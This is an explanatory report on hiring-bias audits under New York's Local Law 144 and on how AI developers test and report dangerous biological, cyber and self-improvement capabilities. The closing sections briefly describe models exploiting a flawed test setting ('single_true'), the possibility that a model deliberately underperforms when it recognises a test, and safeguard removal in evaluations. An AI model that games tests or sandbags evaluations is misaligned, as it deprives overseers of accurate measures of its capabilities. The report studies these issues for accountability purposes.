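The rules let the auditor use test data if there isn't enough historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, and they define test data as any data that is not historical data. DCWP sets no standard for statistical significance and no requirements for creating test data. The published summary must explain why the auditor didn't use historical data and where the test data came from.

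One accepted reason for not using an employer's real record in the audit is that the employer doesn't collect applicants' demographic details. An employer that never asks for those details can therefore get the least strict kind of audit, while one that asks conscientiously is tested on its real record.

Gerchick and colleagues collected audit reports and found that 75% used historical data and 16% used test data. They couldn't tell which the other 9% used. One audit's test data consisted of applicant scores from a random number generator. If such scores don't depend on sex or race, about half of every group will land above the median, and with enough invented applicants the ratios will approach 1 regardless of how the tool treats real people.

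Another audit, BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results (HackerRank's Image Analysis System)* (2024), reported equal selection rates for every group. HackerRank, which sells coding tests to employers, had no self-reported demographic data from applicants, so it used publicly available test data. The auditor's opinion covers results "presented by Company", so HackerRank sourced the data and presented the results, and BABL AI judged whether the results met the criteria.

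### Applicants whose sex or race nobody recorded

Many applicants decline to state their race or sex, and some employers never ask. A company could guess them from names or addresses, but DCWP forbids it: "Imputed or inferred data cannot be used to conduct a bias audit." The ban leaves the missing data missing, but it keeps wrong guesses out of the audit and stops a company from choosing the guessing method that gives the best ratios.

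At least one bias audit has used inferred demographic data. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results of the HackerRank's Plagiarism Detection System* (2024) reports that HackerRank had no self-declared labels for sex and race, so these were inferred, and that the result was "likely to be considered 'Test Data'". The rules' broad definition of test data supports that reading, but the agency's guidance seems to rule it out. BABL AI disclosed the problem and warned that it limited the conclusions.

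When an applicant's sex or race is unknown, the auditor leaves that person out of the ratios. The summary must give the number of such people, but not how many of them the tool selected. Another invented example shows how much this can matter:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex recorded | 90 of 300 (30%) | 78 of 300 (26%) | 0.87 |
| Sex not recorded | 80 of 200 (40%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 0.50 |
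| Everyone | 170 of 500 (34%) | 118 of 500 (23.6%) | 0.69 |

The employer would publish 0.87 and a note that the sex of 400 people was unknown. Nobody would have lied, but neither the auditor nor the reader could see the 0.69 figure.

Gerchick and colleagues measured how far such gaps could move the published results. If *x* people have no recorded group, they assume that all of them might belong to whichever group is under study, and that the tool might have selected none of them or every one:

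lowest possible rate = selected ÷ (applicants + *x*)

highest possible rate = (selected + *x*) ÷ (applicants + *x*)

Dividing a group's lowest and highest possible selection rates by the rate of the most-selected group gives the limits of its impact ratio. In the example, the women's rate could be anywhere from 78 ÷ 700 (11%) to 478 ÷ 700 (68%), so its ratio to the men's recorded 30% could be anywhere from 0.37 to 2.28.

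Of the published audits, 83% lacked data on sex or race for some applicants, and several lacked it for more than half. Where the researchers could calculate limits on the impact ratios, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. This worst case assumes that the applicants with missing data all belong to one group, which the researchers acknowledge is unlikely. The figure would be 28% if those applicants had the same demographic mix as everyone else, but the researchers' reading of the literature suggests that this is also unlikely. Without the missing data, nobody can tell where between 28% and 70% the true figure lies.

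Their proposed remedy, which would take little work, is for auditors to report how the tool treated the unknown applicants as a group. In the example, it selected 120 of the 400. With the men's rate held at 30%, that number narrows the possible range for the women's ratio from 0.37–2.28 to about 0.45–1.57. The range is still wide. The unknown group's 30% selection rate is also close to the 28% rate among applicants whose sex is known, so it would not by itself suggest a problem.

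*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) proposes a longer list of disclosures called the Audit Disclosure Standard. Tomar designed it for audits that compare several ways of reducing a model's bias and recommend one, so only part of it fits New York's audits.

| Field | What the auditor should state | Under Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Candidate set | Every bias fix the audit could have recommended | Not relevant |
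| 2. Criterion and margin | The rule for choosing a fix, including tie-breaks | Not relevant |
| 3. Equivalence class | Which fixes make identical predictions | Not relevant |
| 4. Seed floor | How much results vary on an ordinary rerun with complete data | Not required |
| 5. Realised availability | How many people's demographic details were available | Number of unknowns required |
| 6. Missingness mechanism | Whether details are missing at random or more often in some groups | Not required |
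| 7. Intersectional gaps | Differences between combined groups, such as Black women and white men | Required, as impact ratios |
| 8. Worst-group accuracy | The tool's accuracy for the group it serves worst | Not required |
| 9. Worst-cell identity | Which combined group fares worst, and how often that changes between runs | Visible in the table, for a single run |

Field 6 would add the most in New York. If the employer in the example had known and reported that, among applicants who withheld their sex, men did unusually well and women unusually badly, readers would have had reason to distrust the 0.87. In practice an employer may be able to say only which jobs or application forms produced the gaps in the data, but even that would help.

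Using American census data, Tomar tested whether hiding some or all of the demographic labels changed which bias fix an audit recommended. The recommendation changed in 37% of comparisons. It changed more often, 54% of the time, when Tomar kept all the labels and reran the audit with a different random seed, which also changed the sample. But the experiment hid labels only from the bias fixes and used the full set to measure the results. A New York auditor has no full set, so the finding does not show that published impact ratios are reliable when labels are missing.

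### Reading a published table

A low impact ratio based on historical data is the most informative result these audits produce, because the employer had good reason not to publish it and the figures come from how the tool treated real people. It doesn't prove unlawful discrimination, but it shows applicants, regulators and the vendor's other customers what to investigate. About half the audits in the collection contained such a ratio, so the audits are useful as more than advertising.

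A table of high ratios is weaker evidence, though how much weaker depends on details a careful reader can often check. High ratios based on thousands of the employer's own applicants, with few unknowns, would be fairly reassuring about the stage of hiring the tool handled. Pooled data are evidence about the tool in general, and invented scores are evidence of almost nothing. A reader can also compare audits of the same tool from two years if the second uses new data and the vendor hasn't substantially changed the tool.

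The verdicts that companies attach to the numbers deserve little weight. Gerchick and colleagues found an audit that was based entirely on test data and had a dashboard showing every result in green. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even where most applicants' demographic details were missing, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed anyone.

None of these checks would reveal that a file was false, or that the company had removed awkward records before the auditor saw it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino say that reliance on the client's data is a common problem in AI auditing, although they consider the organisations now seeking audits strongly committed to compliance. They suggest that regulators pick a small share of audited systems at random and examine them in depth, running the software with its developers and auditors to verify the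 data. The city's rules do not provide for such inspections.

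## Audits that software vendors commission of their own products

Vendors of hiring software were paying for bias audits before New York required any. Employers want some assurance that a product won't expose them to a discrimination claim, so a favorable audit helps to sell it. Where no law sets the terms, the vendor and the auditor agree by contract which questions the auditor will answer, which code, data and staff the vendor will provide, what stays confidential, who may read the report, and whether the vendor may comment on it first.

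Outsiders rarely see the contracts for these audits. But computer scientists at Northeastern University who audited the start-up pymetrics in 2020 put their contract, data-sharing protocol and budget online to build confidence in the results, as Wilson explains in *Algorithm Audits*.

### The pymetrics audit

pymetrics had job applicants play twelve short computer games and recommended those who played like an employer's best staff. To build a model for a particular job, it collected games from 50 to 100 high performers already doing that job and trained software to tell them apart from other players. It then ran the model on a separate group, typically more than 10,000 past players who had stated their sex and race. pymetrics claimed that it released a model only if the impact ratios in that test met the four-fifths rule, and this was the claim the academics agreed to check.

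*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes the terms of the pymetrics audit. pymetrics paid a grant to the university rather than fees to the researchers, and paid all of it before they delivered their findings, so it could not withhold money over a bad result. The researchers had to give pymetrics 30 days to fix any problem they found before discussing it in public. The company could comment on drafts, but the auditors made the final decisions and were free to publish unfavourable results. Only the code, the data and the internal manuals were confidential. Four pymetrics employees are co-authors of the paper, although the auditors state that the company did not materially write or alter the methods or results.

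The auditors received eight notebooks, the working files in which pymetrics' data scientists build and test a model. One was a blank template and six came from recent client projects. pymetrics chose five of those six at random, and the sixth came from a client that had asked for extensive changes to the bias test. The auditors focused mostly on the eighth, which came with the data used to train and test its model. They worked on a virtual machine that pymetrics supplied, but did not tell the company what tests they were planning.

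| Question | What the auditors did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code apply the four-fifths rule as documented? | Read the code | Yes, for two sexes and five racial and ethnic groups |
| Do the models use sex or race as an input? | Read the code and checked the training data | No |
| Could a client's biased or fake data get an unfair model past the test? | Fed in manipulated training data | They could not get one through |
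| Could pymetrics' own staff release an unfair model? | Reviewed the release procedure | The software would not stop them, but a checklist of over 100 questions and a second reviewer offered reasonable protection |
| Could the way pymetrics fills in missing game results mislead the test? | Filled the gaps by other methods and ran the test again | Gaps differed between groups, but the model still passed |

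The auditors concluded that pymetrics had passed. Because they read the code and tried to break it, this is good evidence that it did what the company's documents described. But they were guarding against a dishonest client who might try to get a biased model past pymetrics. They assumed that pymetrics itself was acting in good faith and had given them the code and data it really used. They also watched a data scientist build and release a model live. This would have caught an honest mix-up over versions, but a deceitful company could have staged it.

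One weak point was that pymetrics tested its models on past players, who might differ from the people who would apply for the job. If they did, a model could pass the test and still treat real applicants unequally. The auditors could not examine this directly and had to rely on figures from pymetrics, including an internal study comparing its demographic records with those of four clients. They were also reassured by the company's practice of retesting models on real applicants after release, but they had not checked that retesting because the contract excluded it from the audit.

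By agreement, the auditors also did not question the choice of the four-fifths rule, examine combined groups such as Black women, test models customised for particular clients, or ask whether the games measure anything that matters in a job. pymetrics had been interested in testing combined groups, but federal regulators did not recognise them, and the company feared a legal dispute if it chose a less accurate model for the sake of those groups. New York's law now requires impact ratios for combined groups.

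### The HireVue audit

HireVue sells video interviews and game-based tests that are scored by software. It hired O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a consultancy led by Cathy O'Neil, a prominent critic of algorithms. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2021) covers one use of one product line, the ready-made assessments for people early in their careers. The software ranked candidates, and the top group went on to an interview, the bottom group was rejected, and a person reviewed the rest. ORCAA encouraged HireVue to pick a "challenging" case and cautioned that the case might not be typical of HireVue's business. It did not examine the assessments HireVue builds for individual customers.

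ORCAA calls its method an "extended conversation". It interviewed HireVue's staff, a customer, a fairness researcher and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates, asking each how the software could fail them. It then worked with HireVue to rank these concerns, read the company's documents and agreed with the company on a list of repairs. The report does not describe any tests that ORCAA itself ran on the models, or give the fee or contract terms.

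The conversations revealed a problem that could not have been found by analyzing the scores alone. HireVue's software set aside about 5% of videos for human scoring because they contained too little speech, and it did so more often for some ethnic groups. The main reason was that minority candidates more often gave very short answers, such as "I don't know". After confirming that its training data contained enough of these answers, HireVue began scoring them by algorithm, and the gap in human review closed. This did not establish whether the new scores were fair. ORCAA relied on HireVue's own account of which repairs it had made.

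*ORCAA's audit of HireVue is live* (Appel, 2021), a notice on the consultancy's website, sent readers to HireVue to download the report, which ORCAA did not host. Most people would have learned of the audit from HireVue's press release, which gave the conclusion as "[HireVue] assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues" (HireVue, 2021). ORCAA's sentence began "The assessments", meaning the ready-made ones it had examined. HireVue replaced "The" with its company name, which made the finding seem to cover everything it sold.

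In an article that Low (2021) republished, a critic who had read the audit objected to the "partial quote and misleading phrasing" and did not think the report supported such a broad conclusion. The objection is right, but ORCAA also overclaimed when it wrote in the report that HireVue "ensures that every assessment complies with the major legal fair-hiring standard", because an audit of one use case could not establish that.

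The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) uses HireVue as an example to examine whether such audits make software fairer or are "simply good PR". HireVue's audit seems to have been some of each. The company changed how it handled short answers because of the audit, but its best-known change, dropping the analysis of candidates' faces, had begun before the audit started.

Auditors have answered the complaint that the vendor pays and sets the limits. ORCAA pointed out that HireVue had no obligation to hold an audit, and gave it credit for doing so. Wilson and colleagues argued that if only unpaid audits counted as independent, few people could afford to do them, and graduate students would work for nothing. They also thought companies would open their code to outsiders only if they could protect trade secrets. The pymetrics contract shows that a vendor can accept fairly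 strict terms. These arguments are good reasons for commissioned audits to exist, but they don't justify a vendor overstating the result afterwards.

### Checking a claim and judging a product

Software that scored people at random would satisfy the four-fifths rule if there were enough applicants, and an auditor could truthfully confirm that it did. The software would be useless to the employer and would turn good applicants away for no reason. pymetrics set a minimum standard of predictive accuracy for its models, but judging the quality of the predictions wasn't part of the auditors' job.

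The missing property is validity, which for a hiring test means that the scores help predict how well people will do the job. ORCAA tested a narrow version of it, whether HireVue's models matched the scores that trained human reviewers or psychometric tests would have given, and found that they did. But if the reviewers marked people down for their accents, a model that matched them closely would do the same. HireVue was still studying accents when ORCAA wrote its report.

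A second commissioned audit, Landers Workforce Science's *HireVue IO Psychology Audit Executive Summary* (2021), dealt with validity more directly. According to HireVue, the auditor, Richard Landers, interviewed its scientists and read almost 1,000 pages of its documents. Landers praised how the company analyses jobs before designing tests for them and found little difference in pass rates by race, sex or age. Landers also recommended rechecking each assessment on the customer's own applicants once it is in use. HireVue answered that it does this "when technically feasible".

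Wilson and colleagues defend a narrow scope because an auditor needs a standard to test against, and hiring has one written by regulators and backed by case law. As computer scientists, they did not feel qualified to judge the psychology behind the games. pymetrics showed them a confidential presentation on validity, and they urged the company to publish the results. A narrow audit can therefore be honest, provided nobody presents it as an assessment of the whole product.

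### What vendors publish now

The pymetrics games are now part of the Soft Skills Platform of Harver, another vendor. BABL AI audited the platform under New York's law and passed it in July 2025. Harver ran the tests itself, whereas the academics in 2020 had run their own. BABL AI inspected documents and data samples, interviewed staff and watched some of the analysis. Harver tested only the cut-off for "Recommend", although the ratios could differ at the platform's higher tier, "Highly Recommend". BABL AI stated that it "did not certify that the model is 'bias-free'", but pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment*, the summary at the front of the same audit, describes the tools to applicants as "fair and unbiased".

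Eightfold AI, which sells software that matches candidates to jobs, discloses more in *Our bias audit results, published in full* (2026). It gives every group's numbers and repeats BABL AI's warning. It also reports that the calculation by sex covers 23.8 million candidate records and leaves out 75 million, about three-quarters of the total, because the sex was unknown. In every listed group, more than 60% of candidates scored at or above the median for the whole population. This may be because scores come in half-star steps, which can leave many candidates tied at the median. Alternatively, the people left out may have scored lower, but Eightfold does not give their rate.

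More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's personnel software. In June 2025 the company announced that the audit firm Schellman had certified it under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and that the security firm Coalfire had assessed it against the risk framework of America's National Institute of Standards and Technology (Workday, 2025). Both firms examined how Workday runs its AI programme, which does not establish whether its products are biased. Workday's list of products under the ISO certificate names neither its recruiting software nor HiredScore, the hiring-AI company it bought in 2024, though a broader heading such as Human Capital Management may include the recruiting software.

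Workday's *Responsible AI and Bias Mitigation for HiredScore Spotlight* summarises an analysis that Workday commissioned from the consultancy Secretariat. Spotlight grades applicants from A to D on how well they fit a job. Secretariat examined six months of applications to Workday itself, for jobs around New York City, and found "no evidence of disparate impact". The analysis covers only the five job profiles with the most applications and leaves out people who did not state their sex or race. Workday warns that other employers' results may differ. It also declines to say whether Spotlight falls under Local Law 144, though HiredScore's position is that it does not.

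### What a court can make a vendor disclose

Workday is also the defendant in *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal lawsuit in California. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023 after applying for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and getting none. Mobley and the other plaintiffs allege that Workday's tools disadvantage Black, female, older and disabled applicants. Workday denies this and says that its tools assess qualifications and that its customers make the hiring decisions.

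Discrimination law mostly applies to employers, so the plaintiffs first had to show that they could sue a vendor. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court accepted that Workday could be its customers' "agent" because those customers had plausibly delegated to it part of the job of rejecting and advancing candidates. The judge dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims proceed.

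Discovery lets plaintiffs in a lawsuit require a company to produce relevant documents and witnesses to answer questions under oath. Workday had to give the plaintiffs a list of customers, whom they could then subpoena. For months, the plaintiffs' lawyers sent no subpoenas and left whole batches of documents unread. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reprimanded them in the *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026).

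The plaintiffs also asked for Workday's bias tests, including the code, data and results. In May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler denied the request. She held that attorney-client privilege protected the tests because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). According to Favro's *AI Governance*, she agreed that the tests had some value as evidence. The plaintiffs argued that Workday had given up the privilege by advertising its bias testing in an "AI Fact Sheet" and by showing 2023 test data for Spotlight to an outside auditor. They did not get the tests on either ground, and Judge Lin upheld the ruling in June.

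Beeler also declined to make Workday produce its customers' applicant records, because Workday's contracts gave it no right to demand them. But the plaintiffs did get Workday's filings to federal agencies about its own workforce, since Workday uses the same tools in its own hiring.

The plaintiffs therefore got customer names, sworn testimony and government filings, which a commissioned auditor could not have forced Workday to hand over. They did not get Workday's bias-testing code and data, the kind of material pymetrics had voluntarily given its auditors.

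In *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, the law firm Houston Harbaugh advises companies to keep the tests they run for legal advice separate from those they run for regulators. A vendor that followed this advice could test in private and commission another analysis for publication. Nobody outside Workday knows what its privileged tests found, and the results may be good. But a company that cites favourable privileged tests in its defence may have to hand over the data behind them.

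In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to represent nationwide classes of applicants. They cited testimony from a Workday witness that the company's recruiting software handled more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers in 2024, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Workday opposed the request on November 10. It also asked the court to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age-discrimination claim, as Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports.

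Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of those 15,000 people. It also says the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. That comparison is weak evidence because, with roughly one offer for every 13 applications, most applicants would be rejected or hear nothing whatever the software did.

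Workday also points out that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained does not include it. The court has not yet decided whether any of the tools discriminate. It will hear arguments over the classes and the age group on March 9, 2027.

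## How AI developers test and report dangerous capabilities

New York's rules set the formula for a hiring-bias audit, so an employer or vendor influences the result mainly through the data. An AI developer that tests its own model for dangerous capabilities has far more freedom. It decides which danger to look for, picks the tasks, sets the score that would count as concerning, runs the model and interprets the result. It reports its conclusion in the model's system card.

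### From a feared harm to a score

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes four tests of whether the model could help a novice make a known biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI associates that danger with its "High" capability level. A model at the next level, "Critical", could help an expert create a new biological or chemical weapon.

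The tests are based on a threat model, a theory of who might do harm and what stops them now. OpenAI thinks a novice's main obstacle is laboratory skill, especially skill learned through practice. Readers can dispute that theory, but they can't see all the material behind it. To test its safeguards, OpenAI wrote three detailed scenarios, each with a different pathogen and attacker. It showed them only to selected outsiders because the scenarios might help a real attacker.

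Developers can't let a novice build a weapon to see whether a model helps, so they use proxy tasks, which are safer exercises that should require the same skills. For one of the four tests, OpenAI and the consultancy Gryphon Scientific wrote 60 multiple-choice questions meant to stump anyone without hands-on experience. They never published the questions, which keeps the answers out of models' training data but also prevents readers from judging how hard or relevant the questions are.

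OpenAI then set an "indicative threshold", a score that would suggest the model had reached the High level. For these questions it chose 80%, the score a group of experts would get by giving their most common answer to each question. Astra scored 63.33%, but it had refused many of the questions or answered them only in part, as OpenAI trains its models to do with risky requests. When OpenAI counted all of those responses as correct, the score rose to 90%.

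The two percentages correspond to 38 and 54 questions out of 60, so Astra avoided 16. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, excludes refused questions from its scores. By that method Astra would have scored 38 of 44, or 86%. Only the raw score, 38 of 60, falls below the threshold. OpenAI published both figures and relied on the higher one, but a developer that published only the raw score would have reported an accurate but very misleading result.

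| Test | Basis of the threshold | Threshold | Raw score | Refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 322 questions | 36 virologists, about the 80th percentile | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols, 108 questions | 19 scientists with PhDs, 80th percentile | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge, 60 questions | Experts' most common answers | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
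| Errors in unpublished lab protocols, 156 questions | 12 scientists with PhDs, 80th percentile | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Comparing the scores with those of experts makes them easier to interpret, but the groups of experts are small. Only two or three of 12 scientists can score above the 80th percentile, so replacing one of them could move the threshold noticeably. Even if a model outscores scientists on written questions, a novice using it may not be able to do the work in a laboratory.

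Three of the four results were above their thresholds, and OpenAI treated Astra as High "precautionarily". It did not say how many results would have had to fall below their thresholds for it to decide otherwise, or how it weighs these tests against laboratory studies or red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave. Without that information, readers can't reproduce the judgement, though they can compare each score with its threshold.

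### Why a low score may mean little

A high score shows that a model can do something, but a low score may only show that the testers didn't try very hard to get its best performance. This effort, called elicitation, can involve prompting, tools, extra attempts or further training. Developers have a strong incentive to elicit well on benchmarks that they use to market their products, but less on tests for dangerous capabilities, where a low score is more convenient for them.

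In early 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran two of them on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI-research tasks. The older model scored 0.21 and the newer one 0.24. METR, an independent testing organisation, had earlier obtained a score of 0.51 with the older model on the same tasks. The gap between the two testers' scores for the older model was ten times the gap between the two models in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, so differences in set-up may explain part of the gap between testers.

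Scores also depend on how many attempts the model gets at each task. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its own AI-research test, with one attempt per task. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Extra attempts alone can produce a jump of that size. A model with a 15% chance of completing a task has a 73% chance (1 − 0.85⁸) of succeeding at least once in eight independent attempts. The higher figure is the relevant one for a hacker, who can easily see which attempt worked.

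The time allowed for a test can matter just as much. OpenAI's security experts told GPT-6 Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used web browser. They gave it no hints but let it run up to 64 subordinate agents at once. It first succeeded after 29 hours, so a one-day test would have recorded a failure. The build it broke turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and it needed another 12 hours to break the official release.

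A developer that wants to show a model is safe therefore has to show how hard it tried to elicit dangerous capabilities. OpenAI acknowledges in Astra's card that its test results are a lower bound on what the model can do. A model may also deliberately underperform if it recognises a test, and better prompting won't necessarily fix that.

### Results before and after safeguards

A model may fail a dangerous task because it lacks the ability or because it was trained to refuse, and a single score doesn't show which. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, argue that developers should test a model both without its safeguards, to measure its capabilities, and with them, to find out what an attacker could get it to do. Of the model reports they reviewed, only OpenAI's report on o1 included both kinds of results. Anthropic reported results from versions of Claude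 that rarely refused, but not how well its safeguards worked. For Gemini 1.5, Google reported only results with safeguards in place.

They illustrated the point with four models. Since they had no access to versions without safeguards, they measured knowledge with chemistry questions harmless enough to get past the models' filters. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make.

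| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests granted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

Readers need both the knowledge scores and the refusal rates to compare these models. GPT-4o and o1 had similar knowledge scores, but GPT-4o granted far more of the dangerous requests. Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1 refused at similar rates, but o1 would be more useful to anyone who got round its safeguards. These are old models, and Bowen and colleagues did not intend a formal safety assessment, but the same reasoning applies to newer models.

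In one test of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's flagship since November 2026, SecureBio asked the model to help get dangerous DNA past the screening used by companies that make DNA to order. With all its safeguards on, the model refused every time. A version with the biological classifiers (separate programs that block dangerous content) switched off refused only 2.1% of the requests, whereas earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them in the same condition.

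The classifiers were therefore providing nearly all the protection, which a test of the finished product alone would not have shown. This matters because an attacker may bypass the classifiers, and OpenAI can switch them off for trusted customers. SecureBio reported the problem on October 30, and on November 6 OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without classifiers. The public release followed on November 17.

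### From "not dangerous" to "dangerous but contained"

In spring 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind still said their newest models lacked dangerous biological capabilities. That June, critics argued that the published test results mostly did not support such claims.

In its report on the o3 model, for example, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices make known biological threats. o3 matched or beat human experts on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, and did so well on the fourth that the test was barely useful anymore. OpenAI concluded that o3 was still short of the threshold, but did not explain why or say what result would have changed its conclusion.

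Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 has the same problem in its hacking tests. In one set of tests, models attack three simulated computer networks. Anthropic wrote only that Opus 4 achieved "generally higher performance" than an earlier Claude model, which had already succeeded against two of them. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that Opus 4 posed no catastrophic cyber risk.

Some readers defended the high threshold, arguing that most of these tests consist of short, self-contained problems, while a real weapons project takes months of work and a great deal of memory. A model could therefore outscore experts and still be little help to a terrorist. This argument is reasonable, but a developer that accepts it can still say where the threshold is. The argument also doesn't explain why Anthropic thought that Opus 4 might have dangerous biological capabilities and that Sonnet 4, a related model,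 did not.

Developers soon changed their claim. Anthropic had released Opus 4 in May 2025 with extra safeguards because it could not rule out dangerous biological capabilities. In July, OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* announced that the company would treat its new agent as High capability in biology and chemistry and activate the matching safeguards. Before the end of the year, Google DeepMind and xAI also said that their best models might have such dangerous capabilities. All four companies now argued mainly that their safeguards would contain the danger.

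This removes much of the temptation to test half-heartedly at the lower threshold, since the developer has already conceded that threshold. Developers still have that temptation at the next threshold and when they test safeguards, because a weak attack makes the safeguards look strong. On severe biological requests, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.998 out of 1 for safe answers. If each request independently had a 99.8% chance of a safe answer, an attacker who sent 500 requests would have a 63% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer (1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰).

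OpenAI answers that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help rather than one bad reply, and would also have to get past its classifiers and avoid a ban. That is plausible, but it makes the safety claim depend on several defences that outsiders can only partly examine. They can attack a public model's filters, but they can't test the security meant to prevent theft of its weights, the numbers that make up the model.

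### The STREAM standard

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests after consulting 23 experts, some of them from AI companies. Its 28 criteria, a few of which are alternatives, cover:

- the threat a test addresses;
- how the testers built and graded it;
- elicitation;
- the model's performance;
- the human or other baseline;
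- how the developer interpreted the results.

Under STREAM, a developer may leave out details that could help an attacker, as long as it shows those details to an independent organisation and publishes that organisation's statement. STREAM measures only the quality of the reporting, so a poor test can score well if the developer describes it fully.

In October 2025, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the STREAM standard to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the three researchers scored each criterion separately, then all three settled the differences. They sent their assessments to the companies' safety teams for comment before finishing. All three researchers had helped write STREAM. The companies had not had the chance to follow the standard, because their reports came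 out before it did.

Of 23 criteria in their tally, at least one report fully met eight and at least partly met another eight. None of the reports met the remaining seven. The results for individual reports were lower:

| | o3 | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria at least partly met, per test | 11 of 20 on one test, 8 of 22 on another | At most 11 of 23 | At most 5 of 19 |
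| Confidence intervals for the virology test | No | No | Yes |
| Expert scores for the virology test | Yes | Yes | No |
| An example question | No | No | No |
| Full details of elicitation | No | No | No |
| Results that would have changed the conclusion | No | No | No |

Google compared Gemini only with earlier versions of the model, not with human experts, and the comparison showed some improvement. When Reed and colleagues added human scores from other publications, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. One of those comparisons favors Gemini because the human virologists took a harder version of the test.

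The format of that virology test also affected o3's score. OpenAI used a version with one correct choice per question, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio, which created the test, recommends requiring the model to identify every correct statement. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version hid o3's improvement over o1, probably because both models were near the highest score it allowed. SecureBio published its recommendation after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI had not ignored it.

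Anthropic's report covered a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no examples. Readers couldn't tell whether answering them required facts anyone could look up or the planning an attacker would need. Reed and colleagues suggest printing one question with the dangerous details blacked out, as OpenAI did in an earlier publication.

These three reports were chosen because they were among the most detailed available, so the average developer was doing worse. Some developers had published no report on their flagship models.

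### What a late-2026 system card still leaves out

The GPT-6 Astra card improves on its 2025 predecessors by giving a threshold for every biology test, explaining where most of the expert scores came from, and reporting results with and without the adjustment for refusals. For the Critical level, OpenAI also tested a "helpful-only" version of the model, without the usual training to refuse. That version did not always do better. On one test of predicting how mutations change a protein, it scored 0.35 while the ordinary model scored 0.40, and OpenAI used the higher figure.

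OpenAI was also fairly open about faulty tests. In one, a model had to pick which of five candidate proteins binds to a target. It wasn't meant to know that only one did, but some versions of the model inferred this from a setting in the test environment whose name included "single_true". OpenAI is retiring the test. Astra itself scored 0.0%, although picking one protein at random should succeed about a fifth of the time. OpenAI does not explain that result, and it is hard to treat as evidence that Astra knows little about proteins.

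The items missing from all three reports in 2025 have improved less:

| Missing in 2025 | GPT-6 Astra's biology tests |
|---|---|
| An example question | Still missing |
| Full details of elicitation | Tools listed for some tests, a general sentence for the rest |
| Results that would have changed the conclusion | A threshold for each test, but no rule for combining them |

In its general description of elicitation, OpenAI says it tried various methods, "including scaffolding and prompting where relevant" (scaffolding is software that lets a model use tools and work in steps). The text on the four High-level tests does not specify which prompts OpenAI used or how many attempts it allowed. The card gives more detail about tools, attempts and running time for cybersecurity, where OpenAI had concluded that the model was dangerous. Such details are most valuable when a developer concludes that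 a model falls short of a threshold, because weak elicitation could produce that conclusion.

OpenAI introduced three new tests in this card, with provisional thresholds for the Critical level based on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored below every threshold, but readers can't check whether OpenAI fixed the thresholds before it saw the scores. Under STREAM, a report should state whether the developer registered its criteria in advance.

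OpenAI also tests for AI self-improvement, the risk that a model could greatly speed up the development of its successors. Astra fixed 32 of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research (78.05%). In the September card, OpenAI reports that this is below its threshold for High capability but does not give even the threshold, so readers could not tell how close the model came. Eleven weeks after that, OpenAI rated a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, as High in this category.

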